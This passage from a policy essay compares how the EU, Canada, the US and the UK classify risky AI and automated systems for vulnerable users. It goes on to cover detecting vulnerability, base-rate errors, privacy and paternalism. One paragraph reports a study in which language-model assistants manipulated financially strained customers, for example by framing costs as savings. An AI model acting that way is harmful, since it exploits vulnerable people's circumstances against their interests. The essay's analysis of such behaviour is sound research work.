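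The classification guidelines are late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission released its draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but had not appeared by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A court could therefore take a different view of the returned forms.

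### Canada's points

Canada scores each system separately. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. Before launch, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in which each answer earns points. The total is the raw impact score. Its share of the maximum determines the level:

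| Share of the maximum | Level |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I |
| 26% to 50% | II |
| 51% to 75% | III |
| 76% to 100% | IV |

The level determines which duties apply. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

The questionnaire includes a direct question about vulnerability, "Are clients in this line of business particularly vulnerable?" A yes adds three points, which is less than 3% of the maximum score of well over a hundred. It can change a system's level only if the score is already within three points of a cutoff. The department also has to give one answer for all its clients, so an office where a tenth of them are vulnerable could get the same three points as one where nearly all of them are.

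Safeguards can lower a system's score by more than the three points that having vulnerable clients adds. The department also answers questions about measures such as consultation, testing and appeals. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for these, it can deduct 15% from its raw score. A raw score of 60, for example, would drop by nine points to 51, and the deduction is larger than three points for any raw score above 20. The deduction may be fair, because safeguards do reduce harm. But a department can earn it without showing that vulnerable clients use those safeguards, which is a concern given how few people appeal.

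Other questions may capture more of the effect. The department rates the impact on people's rights, health and economic interests, each on a four-step scale. It also rates how reversible and how long-lasting the effects are. The usual grid of likelihood and severity leaves out duration, so including it is an improvement for people who cannot leave. The ratings still depend on whom the department has in mind. An official who pictures a typical applicant may rate a wrongly refused benefit as a brief problem, but the problem lasts longer for someone who can't manage an appeal.

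Users' inability to refuse follows mostly from the directive's scope, because nearly every system it covers serves people without an alternative. Someone who needs a Canadian visa, for example, can only apply to the Canadian government. Asking whether users can refuse would therefore distinguish few federal systems, but it would matter a great deal if Canada extended the questionnaire to private firms.

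Departments assess themselves, as providers do in the EU, but they must publish the results, so outsiders can read and challenge the departments' answers about vulnerable clients. The public will learn less from the EU database about why a provider considers its system exempt.

### The US definition

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how US federal agencies are run, defined "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, its April 2025 rules for the government's own use of AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists such effects, including those on access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and critical government services.

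This definition includes much of what is on the EU's list of essential services and is broader in some respects, since it includes housing. It does not mention vulnerable people. An agency could consider them when judging whether an effect is significant, but two agencies could reasonably do so differently.

The words "principal basis" leave more room for argument than the EU's rules do. Suppose an American agency used a tool like Smart Check, and staff investigated each flagged application before deciding. The agency might say that it based the decision on the investigation and that the flag was only a starting point. A critic could reply that the flag caused the investigation, which was itself an action with a significant effect. Under the EU's draft guidelines, having a human investigator would not change the tool's risk class.

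Agencies have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in writing, for example where they would seriously impede critical operations. A March 2024 memorandum had also required agencies to let people opt out of some AI systems and deal with a human, where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped that requirement. Opt-outs can hide faults, but without an opt-out, a claimant has to wait for a bad decision and then appeal.

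The memorandum applies only to federal agencies. Many low-income Americans get health insurance and help with food through programmes that the federal government largely funds but the states run. A state agency that uses its own software to check whether people qualify does not have to follow the memorandum.

### The UK's financial rules, without AI classes

The FCA has no high-risk class for AI. A bank that introduces a chatbot has to meet the same duties as before, including the Consumer Duty. The Duty requires more care where customers are more likely to be vulnerable, so how much care is needed depends on the deployment. A bank would need to take more care with a bereavement chatbot than with one that gives branch opening times, even if both ran on the same model. The firm makes this judgement first, and the FCA can challenge it afterwards.

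The Duty deals with dependence more indirectly, by forbidding firms to put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who want to switch or leave. This helps people whom a firm has made dependent, for example through a needlessly difficult cancellation process. It does less for customers whom no other lender would accept because of their debts.

A separate set of rules, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. The UK uses these rules together instead of classifying AI systems. In 2026, a review for the FCA's board considered whether they were still adequate.

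*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that the framework is sound. It drew on 140 written submissions and found that respondents wanted clearer guidance on the existing rules, not different ones. Firms that have already paid to comply have little reason to ask for a new system, though consumer groups also took part. In his foreword, Sheldon Mills calls himself "an almost former regulator" and says he helped to build the Consumer Duty, so his approval of it is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

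His review describes an "autonomy spectrum", which runs through five roles that a person can have when working with AI. For a bank customer who has fallen behind on a loan, the roles might look like this:

- **Operator:** a member of staff uses AI as a tool to draft a letter.
- **Collaborator:** the member of staff and the AI plan how to handle the case together.
- **Consultant:** the AI compares repayment plans and recommends one, and the member of staff decides.
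- **Approver:** the AI prepares a plan, and the member of staff authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI agrees plans within set limits, and the member of staff watches the results.

Mills uses this spectrum of roles to explain how the risks change. Near the start, the main questions are whether the AI is accurate and whether people rely on it too much. Later questions concern consent, accountability and how customers get redress. He doesn't attach a list of duties to each role, so the roles aren't risk tiers, though they look similar.

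The spectrum measures only the AI's independence. An AI agent that moves a wealthy customer's savings between accounts and one that arranges repayments for someone in hospital could both be at the observer stage, and the Duty would have to account for the difference in the customers' vulnerability. Independence still matters for vulnerable customers, because a member of staff who approves each plan might notice that a customer sounds confused, while an observer who sees only weekly figures probably wouldn't. As an AI becomes more independent, the care needed should therefore increase most for services with many vulnerable customers.

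Mills makes seven recommendations, one of which is to monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt the rules. The FCA's board and executives will decide how to respond. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, and updated it on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the FCA's support. Examples are easier to revise than a list in legislation, which suits fast-changing technology, but they are harder to enforce because a firm that departs from one hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

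The largest gap is probably outside the firms that the FCA regulates. Consumer research for the review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to redress won't apply. People were most willing to let AI make decisions about complicated or high-stakes matters such as debt advice, pensions and investments. A person in debt who would be protected by the Consumer Duty as a bank's customer may not have that protection when they follow advice from a general-purpose tool. Mills recommends adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates and developing a trusted public-interest AI service to help people with money. The EU's list of high-risk uses has a similar gap, because it does not include general advice about debt.

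## Can a firm tell which of its users are vulnerable?

Both the Consumer Duty and Canada's questionnaire depend on an organisation knowing something about how vulnerable its users are. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, based on 17,950 interviews at randomly chosen addresses. Interviewees answered questions about their health, savings, recent troubles and confidence with money. The FCA counted anyone whose answers matched a characteristic under one of its four drivers of vulnerability, whether or not they described themselves as vulnerable. The most common driver was low resilience (26% of adults), followed by negative life events (20%), low capability (17%) and poor health (9%).

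If a product's users resemble the adult population, the chance that ten of them picked at random include nobody vulnerable is 0.51 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 840. The answer to "Will vulnerable people use this system?" is therefore yes for almost every mass-market product, so an assessor can't use the question to put a banking app and a parcel tracker in different tiers. Canada asks whether clients are "particularly" vulnerable, which is better, but an official needs to know how much vulnerability is ordinary to answer that.

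The share also depends on which questions the interviewers ask. The FCA's older, shorter list of characteristics gives 44% for the same year, rather than 49%. On the newer list, 76% of unemployed people and 73% of people in households with an income under £15,000 have a characteristic of vulnerability, but so do 37% of people in households with an income of £50,000 or more.

### Waiting for people to say so

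The simplest way to find out who is vulnerable is to let customers tell the firm. The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) reports a survey from March and April 2024 that included 1,000 consumers with characteristics of vulnerability, of whom only 4 in 10 had ever told any of their financial providers about their circumstances. The share who had told a particular firm must be lower, because someone with a bank, an insurer and a pension company may have told only the bank.

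The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) also reports that 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to speak up. Interviewers asked this only of the 417 people who had disclosed something. If the 19% is a share of those 417, as seems likely, only about 8% of vulnerable consumers both told a provider and felt encouraged to do so.

About a quarter of vulnerable consumers said they would be uncomfortable explaining their situation. Many of them felt embarrassed or didn't want firms to treat them differently, and some feared a worse deal. One in five of them did not know that their provider could do anything to help. The researchers also held 20 longer interviews and changed the names. Louise had told no firm about her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". Isaac kept his gambling addiction from his bank because he expected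 the bank to block his gambling, and he wanted to deal with the problem another way.

People with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to reveal a difficulty. Abigail, who has paranoid schizophrenia, found it too hard to tell anyone the full extent of her situation. In the SIM-VAIL tests, chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, so a firm that relies on customers to disclose their difficulties will probably miss some of those it most needs to know about.

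Customers who disclose a vulnerability give the firm better information than any software could infer, because they can say what would help. Of those who had disclosed, 74% thought the provider asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. Some firms then fail to keep or use the information. Bridget, who is blind, said firms keep asking her to read out reference numbers, and they always adjust in the end but never remember. The FCA found that call handlers at some banks didn't check what colleagues had already recorded about a customer.

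### Firms that found nobody

Staff can also notice signs that a customer doesn't mention, such as confusion or distress on the phone, but this depends heavily on whether they are looking. In the FCA's 2023/24 Wealth Survey, among firms with retail clients, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms had not identified any customers in vulnerable circumstances.

Most of the zeros are likely to come from the firms' methods rather than their clients' wealth. If clients were vulnerable at the 37% rate of better-off households, a firm with only ten clients would have about a 1% chance of having no vulnerable ones. That rate is based on income, not wealth, and people with large portfolios are probably less often short of savings. But they still fall ill, lose husbands and wives, and grow old, and 44% of people aged 75 or over show a characteristic of vulnerability. *Our Consumer Duty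 focus areas* lists wealth managers' poor identification of vulnerable clients among the problems the FCA wants to tackle.

Staff are least able to judge whether customers are vulnerable when they rarely talk to them. The FCA found that firms with mainly digital services had particular trouble spotting vulnerability, and replacing a phone line with a chatbot removes another chance to hear that somebody is struggling. The FCA gives no figure for how often trained staff recognise a vulnerable customer, so it is hard to say how many more a firm would miss after making that change.

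A firm's efforts to support vulnerable users can also stop at identifying them. The FCA surveyed 38 firms for a review published in July 2026 (Panayi, 2026, *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*). When asked how they adapted their products for vulnerable customers, many firms described how they identified those customers (Tuahene, 2026, *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*).

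### One label for very different people

Even if a firm could identify everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability, it would still know little about who needs help. In the 1,500-consumer survey, 15% of vulnerable consumers had failed to get information they needed from a firm, against 13% of everyone else. With groups of 1,000 and 500, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The figure was 32% among people who combined poor health, a negative life event and low resilience. That group must have been much smaller, so the 32% is imprecise, but a gap this wide is harder to attribute to chance.

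The FCA found a steeper pattern when it asked adults whether a health condition made phoning customer services confusing and difficult:

| Drivers of vulnerability | Found phone calls confusing and difficult because of their health |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 7% |
| Two | 16% |
| All four | At least 51% |

Part of this rise comes from the question itself. Everyone with all four drivers has poor health by definition, while most people with one driver don't, because only 9% of adults have the health driver. So the table is stronger evidence that ill people with other problems struggle on the phone than that each extra driver adds difficulty of its own. It still shows that a single "vulnerable" box would hide large differences between people.

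Of the adults with a characteristic of vulnerability, 63% have one driver, 27% two, 8% three and 2% all four, so people with all four make up at most about 1% of adults. A single flag for vulnerability would not distinguish a recently divorced accountant with good savings from a blind man who has just lost his job.

Firms that try to separate vulnerable customers by driver of vulnerability run short of cases. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review that included a survey of 56 firms, describes one firm that combined all its data on vulnerable customers for this reason. A firm may know of too few cases because it detects them poorly or because it has few customers.

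### Clues in payments, calls and chats

Firms that can't rely on disclosure or staff can look for clues in the data they already hold. The simplest clues are financial. In the FCA's 2026 review, one firm selling high-risk products compared each customer's deposits with their declared income. Staff then reviewed everyone above a threshold individually, considering their declared wealth and trading history. They closed accounts where customers were borrowing to trade, checked on the welfare of some who deposited often, and found that other cases were less worrying than they had looked.

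*Detecting Consumers' Financial Vulnerability using Open Banking Data* (2023) studies payday borrowers through bank records from 70 UK institutions, shared with the customers' permission. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats each borrower as moving between two financial conditions that nobody observes directly, and infers the current one from changes in payments and borrowing. This catches changes that a yearly survey would miss. But because the condition is hidden, there is no simple record of who was really in trouble, which makes the model's mistakes hard to count.

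Payment data can be wrong before any model uses it. Another firm in the FCA's review found that it was miscategorising some payments to the tax authority and recognising gambling payments inconsistently. It tested and corrected its rules, which improved its accuracy by 12.8%. Until then, a problem gambling flag based on those categories would have missed some gamblers.

Detection is easier to check when a firm looks for something narrower than vulnerability. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes software at Australia's largest bank that looks for abusive messages in payment descriptions. A former partner might, for example, send one cent with a threat attached. The model uses features ranging from simple facts about the transaction to scores for toxicity and emotion. The bank's vulnerability specialists check the cases the model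 flags, and the bank retrains it on their verdicts. These checks reveal false alarms but not abuse the model missed.

The law firm Linklaters notes that the FCA has cited as good practice an AI tool that reviews call recordings for mentions of potential characteristics of vulnerability. Linklaters also warns that such tools can build in assumptions that harm particular groups of customers. Accents are an obvious risk, because errors in the transcript lead to errors in which callers are flagged. Some tools also ignore the voice. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a paper on voice AI, quotes the documentation of a commercial sentiment tool that works from the transcript. Such a tool would miss the distress of a caller who says "I'm fine" while crying.

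Chats are easier to search, since they are already text. One firm in the FCA's 2026 review added a chatbot that looks for keywords linked to vulnerability and passes those customers to the right team first. Over six months, the average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. These figures measure how quickly customers got help after the firm introduced in-app chat, not how many vulnerable customers the keywords missed. A search for "died" would flag a customer whose phone died but miss one who writes that her husband is no longer with her.

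Language models can use context that keyword searches miss, but they still depend on what the customer writes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) sorts each message to a companion chatbot into one of five categories, using up to four earlier messages as context. Four categories are for vulnerable messages (distress with an outside cause, inner distress, requests for help with personal struggles, and strong beliefs about oneself or the world), and the fifth is for everything else. The scheme is meant to classify messages rather than people. The question from the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, who asked how to lose weight without a gym, would probably count as a request for help at most, and it doesn't mention the illness that makes the answer dangerous.

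One way to limit overconfidence is to let the software return an inconclusive result. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) uses language models to look for circumstances such as homelessness in police reports. The model has to quote the passages it relies on and then choose between "positive", "inconclusive" and "negative". An officer can check a quotation in seconds, whereas a score alone is harder to check.

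There is little evidence that any of these methods is accurate. The FCA gives no detection rates for the tools it describes, and no study has yet compared staff, payment data and chat analysis on the same customers. Such a study would need a reliable account of who was vulnerable, but clinicians in the SIM-VAIL tests agreed only moderately when they rated the same conversations.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

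A detector's sensitivity is the share of vulnerable people it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people it does not flag. Suppose a firm has 100,000 users and a detector with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These numbers are invented, and the percentages may be too high for a tool that reads short chats.

| | Half of users are vulnerable | 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
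| Vulnerable users | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 35,000 | 1,400 |
| Missed | 15,000 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, it correctly flags 70% of the 2,000 vulnerable users (1,400 people) and wrongly flags 10% of the 98,000 others (9,800 people), so seven out of eight flags are wrong.

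The first column roughly describes a firm that looks for any characteristic of vulnerability. Its flags are mostly right, but they add little to what the firm could have assumed without them, and 15,000 people get no flag. The second column is closer to a firm that looks for the people at greatest risk, such as those with all four drivers, who are rarer still.

A supplier could mislead a buyer without lying by quoting the detector's accuracy, meaning the share of all users it classifies correctly. That share is 80% in the first case and 89.6% in the second, so the detector appears to improve even though its flags become less useful. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate in the second case.

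For half the flags to be right when 2% of users are vulnerable, a detector with the same sensitivity could wrongly flag no more than 1,400 of the 98,000 other users. That requires a specificity of 98.6%. A second test as accurate as the original detector, applied only to the 11,200 flagged users, would also make half the flags right. It would flag 980 of the 1,400 vulnerable users and 980 of the 9,800 others. However, the firm would then miss 1,020 vulnerable people instead of 600. This also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same transcript.

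Staff could review the flags instead. At ten minutes each, 11,200 reviews would take one person nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of work, and a reviewer who finds nothing seven times out of eight may stop looking carefully. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the firm does next, since offering a phone call does less damage than blocking a payment.

### What data protection law allows

UK data protection law lets firms record that a customer is vulnerable, but the rules depend on the type of information. The UK GDPR treats health information as a special category, which a firm may use only if it meets an extra condition, such as having the customer's explicit consent. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds a condition for protecting the finances of adults who are less able to protect themselves because of illness, injury or disability. This condition applies where the firm can't reasonably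 get consent or where asking for it would defeat the purpose. Information about debt or bereavement is ordinary personal data, so the rules are looser, but a firm still needs a legal basis for using it.

A flag that a firm infers is harder to justify than one based on what a user has disclosed. Software that concludes from a customer's pharmacy payments that she has depression creates health data she never gave to anyone. The law requires firms to collect only the data they need, keep it accurate, and delete it once they no longer need it. Any detector like the one in the 2% column has trouble meeting the accuracy requirement. Firms would also struggle to know when to delete a flag for grief, because nobody can say when the grief stops being relevant.

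A firm may often avoid the difficulty by recording what a customer needs but not why. A note saying "Send letters in large print" is enough for a bank to help the customer, and it reveals less than a diagnosis. This approach doesn't work when the customer needs someone to be alert to gambling or fraud.

*Identifying and Supporting Financially Vulnerable Consumers in a Privacy-Preserving Manner* (2021) proposes giving customers control of the evidence through verifiable credentials. A trusted body, perhaps a clinic or a charity, issues a digitally signed statement, which the customer keeps on a phone. Any firm that sees the statement can check the signature, so customers would not have to prove the same thing again to every provider. This would help Bridget more than Isaac, who doesn't want his bank to know at all.

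Limits on reuse matter because the same information is valuable to a salesperson. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested language-model assistants that manipulate customers according to their vulnerabilities. When customers were under financial strain, the assistants most often presented the cost as a saving or an investment, doing so in 72% to 77% of cases. Simple detectors based on word counts were poor at catching the manipulation, and the best averaged about 70 on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

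### What happens if a firm measures only the people it knows about

The Consumer Duty requires firms to look for groups of customers who are worse off. A firm that counts customers as vulnerable only if they have told it so can wrongly conclude that vulnerable customers do better than others. Suppose a firm has 10,000 vulnerable customers and 10,000 who are not vulnerable. Of the vulnerable customers, 4,000 have told the firm, and 20% of them get a poor outcome because the firm helps them. The other 6,000 have not told it, and 35% of them get a poor outcome, compared with 15% of the customers who are not vulnerable. The firm would compare the 20% rate among those who told it with a rate of 22.5% among everyone else, although the true rates are 29% for vulnerable customers and 15% for the rest.

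The firm's records show a rate of 20% for "vulnerable customers". Everyone else includes the 6,000 who kept quiet, so their rate is:

(0.35 × 6,000 + 0.15 × 10,000) ÷ 16,000 = 22.5%

On these figures, vulnerable customers appear to do slightly better than the rest, but their true rate of poor outcomes is 29%, compared with 15% for the others. The comparison is misleading because the silent customers are missing from the vulnerable group and make the other group look worse.

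The known group can also look worse than vulnerable customers as a whole, if most people disclose only once something has gone wrong. In the 20 interviews, people mostly disclosed when they had an obvious reason to. Marcus, for example, told his lender that he had lost his job because he needed to discuss his repayments. A firm can't tell from its own records whether it is making this error or the opposite one. The finding that 74% of people who disclosed thought their provider then asked the right questions may be skewed too, since people who expected a bad response may have kept quiet.

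### Counting people without flagging them

To choose an oversight tier, a firm needs to know roughly how many of its users are vulnerable and how they fare, but not who they are. In the FCA's survey, interviewers ask people about both their circumstances and their experiences with firms, and analysts compare the groups without flagging anyone's bank account. A supplier could do the same on a small scale by inviting a random sample of its chatbot users to answer a few questions and, with their permission, matching the answers to what happened in their chats.

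Before launch, a firm has no users to ask, but it can start with published figures. In the FCA's survey, 66% of renters have a characteristic of vulnerability, compared with 36% of people who own their homes outright. A lender that plans to serve tenants can therefore expect a larger share of its customers to be vulnerable than one that serves retired homeowners.

Even a detector that is too inaccurate to flag individuals can help to count them, provided that somebody has measured its errors. The correction is:

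true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 2% example, the detector flagged 11.2% of users, so the formula gives (0.112 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02, the correct share. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the firm assumed 90% and the true figure were 89%, the formula would give 3.6%, almost double the correct share.

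Surveys also work poorly for rare groups. A random sample of 1,000 users can estimate a share near 50% to within about three percentage points, but it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of users. The firm would have to interview about 20,000 users to find 200 people from that group.

Some people hardly appear in surveys. The FCA warns that its survey probably under-represents people with severe conditions, because taking part is harder for them. The survey also leaves out domestic abuse and seeking asylum, partly because the subjects are so sensitive. The FCA's estimate of the share of adults who are digitally excluded, meaning that they rarely or never use the internet or use it poorly, fell from 7% in 2022 to 2% in 2024. Part of that fall is real, but part arose because the FCA no longer had reliable outside figures on internet use to adjust its sample with.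 A survey offered at the end of a chatbot conversation would miss these people completely, along with everyone who left the conversation early.

Counting vulnerable users also can't get help to a particular person. Bridget has already told her providers that she is blind, but they still ask her to read out reference numbers. A survey wouldn't change that. She needs the next member of staff to read the note.

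## When does extra protection become paternalism?

Isaac hid his gambling addiction from his bank because he was afraid of being blocked. He would have had less reason to hide it if the bank had tested its app with fictional gamblers and then checked how real ones were doing. Those steps would have cost the bank money without restricting Isaac's choices.

Paternalism means limiting a person's choices for their own good without their agreement. Testing, monitoring and outside audits burden the firm, so they are seldom paternalistic. Blocks, spending caps, refusals and identity checks burden the user, and objections about paternalism are mostly to these measures. A rule that asks only for "more protection" for vulnerable people could lead a firm to adopt either kind of measure.

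| Measure | Who bears the burden | What a user loses if she never needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, logging, outside audit | The firm | Nothing directly |
| A staffed phone line beside the chatbot | The firm | Nothing, unless the firm makes her use it |
| Monitoring of conversations | Mostly the firm | Some privacy |
| A delay before a risky payment | Both | Time, and occasionally an opportunity |
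| Proof of age or identity | The user | Privacy, or access if she has no documents |
| A block or cap that she did not choose | The user | The choice |
| A refusal to answer | The user | The answer |

Burdens on the firm can still affect its users. A small debt charity that has to pay for an audit may switch off its chatbot, and a lender may decide that customers who need careful handling cost too much to serve. But requiring an audit, unlike imposing a spending cap, doesn't involve deciding what is good for any particular person.

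### The argument against protecting people by group

Xu and colleagues reject lists of vulnerable groups partly because the lists have gaps, but they also have a moral objection that would apply to a complete list. Calling people fragile changes how others treat them and suggests that the problem is with them when it may be with the service. It also gives staff or software a reason to override what they say they need. Lists also base protection on identity, so people on them face restrictions even when they are in no danger, and articulate people who are not on them get the least help.

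A company that bars people with psychiatric diagnoses from its humanlike chatbot would shut out a woman with bipolar disorder who has been well for eight years and wants to practise for job interviews. If she protested that she was well, her diagnosis would be a reason to discount what she said. A recently widowed accountant would have full access, even if she had talked to the chatbot every night since the funeral.

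Users also adapt to such rules by learning which disclosures trigger restrictions, as Xu and colleagues point out. Isaac kept quiet even before anyone had restricted him.

Xu and colleagues would still treat membership in a vulnerable group as a reason to start with more care, but would base the response on the conversation. The software should infer only what it needs for that response. It can avoid agreeing that the parked cars outside are a signal without concluding that the user has psychosis. Users should be able to dispute its assessment, and milder, reversible measures should come first.

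This depends on people showing signs of danger in time, and some don't. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem only for children, but it applies to adults too. They say that adults who are growing dependent on a chatbot usually feel that things are going well, so they have nothing to report. The 17-year-old recovering from anorexia gave no sign either.

One proposal is for software to look for early signals of vulnerability, such as a user describing a shrinking social life or getting upset when the chatbot is unavailable. Its proponents accept that current systems can't do this reliably. Until a system can, a firm that stops using lists of vulnerable groups has to choose between giving every user a little protection and protecting some users late.

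### Asymmetric paternalism

Many rules restrict people for the sake of others. A taxpayer would be better off if she alone were exempt, but she gains when everyone pays. Paternalistic rules restrict people for their own sake, and Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for them that they called asymmetric paternalism. A measure passes if it does a lot of good to people who make mistakes and little or no harm to people who don't. In symbols, it is worth having if:

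(p × B) − ((1 − p) × C) − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is what each of them gains from the measure, C is what it costs each of the others, I is the cost per person of running it, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits per person.

Suppose that 2% of the people who ask a chatbot about weight loss have a history of eating disorders. The company could move the advice to see a professional from the last line of the answer to the first. Say this is worth 50 points to each person with such a history and costs everyone else 0.1 points of irritation. Leaving out running costs and profits, the average gain is:

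(0.02 × 50) − (0.98 × 0.1) = 0.90

Refusing to discuss weight loss at all might protect the 2% slightly better, at 60 points each, but cost everyone else 2 points for the lost advice:

(0.02 × 60) − (0.98 × 2) = −0.76

With these invented numbers, refusing does more harm than good. Refusing becomes the better choice once about 16% of users have such a history, so an eating disorder clinic's chatbot could sensibly refuse questions that a general chatbot should answer.

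The test depends on judging correctly what counts as a mistake. A gambler who loses £50 a week may be making one, or may enjoy gambling as other people enjoy football. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long defended nudges, which steer people without forbidding anything. He writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, though very strong evidence could justify a ban. Others, including the philosopher Sarah Conly, defend coercion more readily, and Sunstein thinks George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, now seems to agree with them. The dispute is partly about how much mild measures achieve.

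### Blocks that customers switch on themselves

UK banks have tried a mild measure on a large scale, a gambling block that customers can switch on to make their bank refuse card payments to gambling companies. Starling and Monzo introduced the blocks in 2018 at the suggestion of the charity Money and Mental Health, and 81% of firms in the sector had one by 2024, according to Bond (2025), in *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block*. Monzo lets customers decide in advance how long they must wait before a block comes off, from 24 hours to 364 days, so someone who wants to gamble has to wait for as long as they chose when they were calmer.

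Monzo reports that more than 275,000 customers have an active gambling block, and that fewer than 10% of those who switch one on later switch it off. These customers had already decided to stop or cut down, so their persistence is little evidence of how to reach anyone else.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a randomised trial of prompts at Danske Bank, with 9,701 customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling within 30 days. Some received a message about the bank's free tools. Others received one suggesting that most people underestimate what they spend, and a control group received nothing. Although 64% of customers opened their message, almost nobody acted on it:

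| Group | Set up a block or limit | Change in weekly gambling deposits compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.0% | – |
| "Free tools" message | 1.1% | −1.2% |
| "How much spent" message | 0.8% | −3.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The team's summary describes slight increases in tool use after both messages, but tool use was lower after the second message than with no message. The fall in deposits could be real but too small for the trial to confirm.

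A bank that imposed gambling limits would have to decide whom to limit, and spending is a poor guide. The Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier studies of bank data that found some heavy gamblers who could afford their spending, at least for a while, and others who spent less but more than they could afford. A flat cap would therefore restrict some people who can afford their losses and miss others who can't. Some people already get round gambling blocks with a second account or another way of paying, and a customer who never wanted the block has more reason to try. The team instead suggests that banks let customers set and change blocks in the app without contacting staff.

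### Friction, checks and refusals

The Consumer Duty forbids unreasonable barriers, but, as the FCA explains, it also requires firms to put "appropriate friction" into their services to reduce the risk of harm and give customers time to think. A one-day wait could be either, depending on what it delays. It protects customers from an impulse when they ask to remove a gambling block, but mostly protects the firm's income when they ask to close an account.

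Fraud checks pass the asymmetric test fairly easily. If a bank holds a large transfer to a new payee while it phones the customer, it delays a legitimate payment by an hour or a day, but may protect a victim's savings. The burden on customers is greater if nobody phones, or if the customer is deaf and the bank offers only a phone call.

An affordability check that ends in refusal is harder to judge, because waiting won't get the borrower the loan. Refusal spares some people a debt they could never repay, but it leaves others without the car repair they needed to get to work, some of whom would have repaid the loan.

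Closing an account goes further. The trading firm in the FCA's 2026 review had staff look at each flagged customer first. Closing every flagged account would have shut out some customers whose cases were less worrying than they looked. The prospect of such treatment also affects people the firm never refuses, such as those who keep quiet because they fear a worse deal.

### The dignity of risk

The asymmetric test includes the burden a restriction places on people who don't need it. The disability movement added that people who do need some protection can also lose out because of it, since taking risks is part of an ordinary life. Staff in disability services have decided when adults go to bed and what they eat, and have stopped them from seeing friends alone.

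The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities. Robert Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha and had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. Before becoming full members of a youth club in Stockholm, people had to learn to find their own way to its rooms in the city centre. Sometimes the leaders took a group to an unfamiliar district and left them to get home by asking strangers and finding the right bus.

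In a workshop in Örebro, fifteen deaf workers with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman told Perske that other workers could hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught these men to watch for it rather than taking them off the job.

Perske argued that removing all risk harms people's dignity and development, and makes others respect them less. He gave the example of two teenagers in an American institution who wanted to join the search for a ten-year-old boy lost in freezing weather. They had to ask permission, which took some time to get. They found the boy, and the staff then realised that 75 other teenagers there could have helped.

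Perske's evidence is an admiring visitor's stories, with no count of accidents, so it is weak evidence of safety. But he asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to what each person could do, which is more modest than leaving people alone. The foreman's method also applies to AI. A bank whose chatbot confuses customers with memory problems could send them a written summary after each chat and let them keep using the chatbot.

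The comparison with workshops has limits. The men in Örebro could see the lathe, but a user can't weigh a chatbot's risks if nobody has told her about them. The factory also didn't profit from its workers' injuries, whereas a gambling company or an app that profits from long conversations has a motive to describe its customers' losses as their free choice.

### Guessing who is a child

Labelling users as vulnerable is easiest to defend when they are children, but a company first has to identify which users are children. In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to under-18s. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. If the result is uncertain, the account gets the under-18 version, which reduces content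 such as gore, sexual or romantic role play and advice on unhealthy dieting. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the current version, which has the same name, also bars romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

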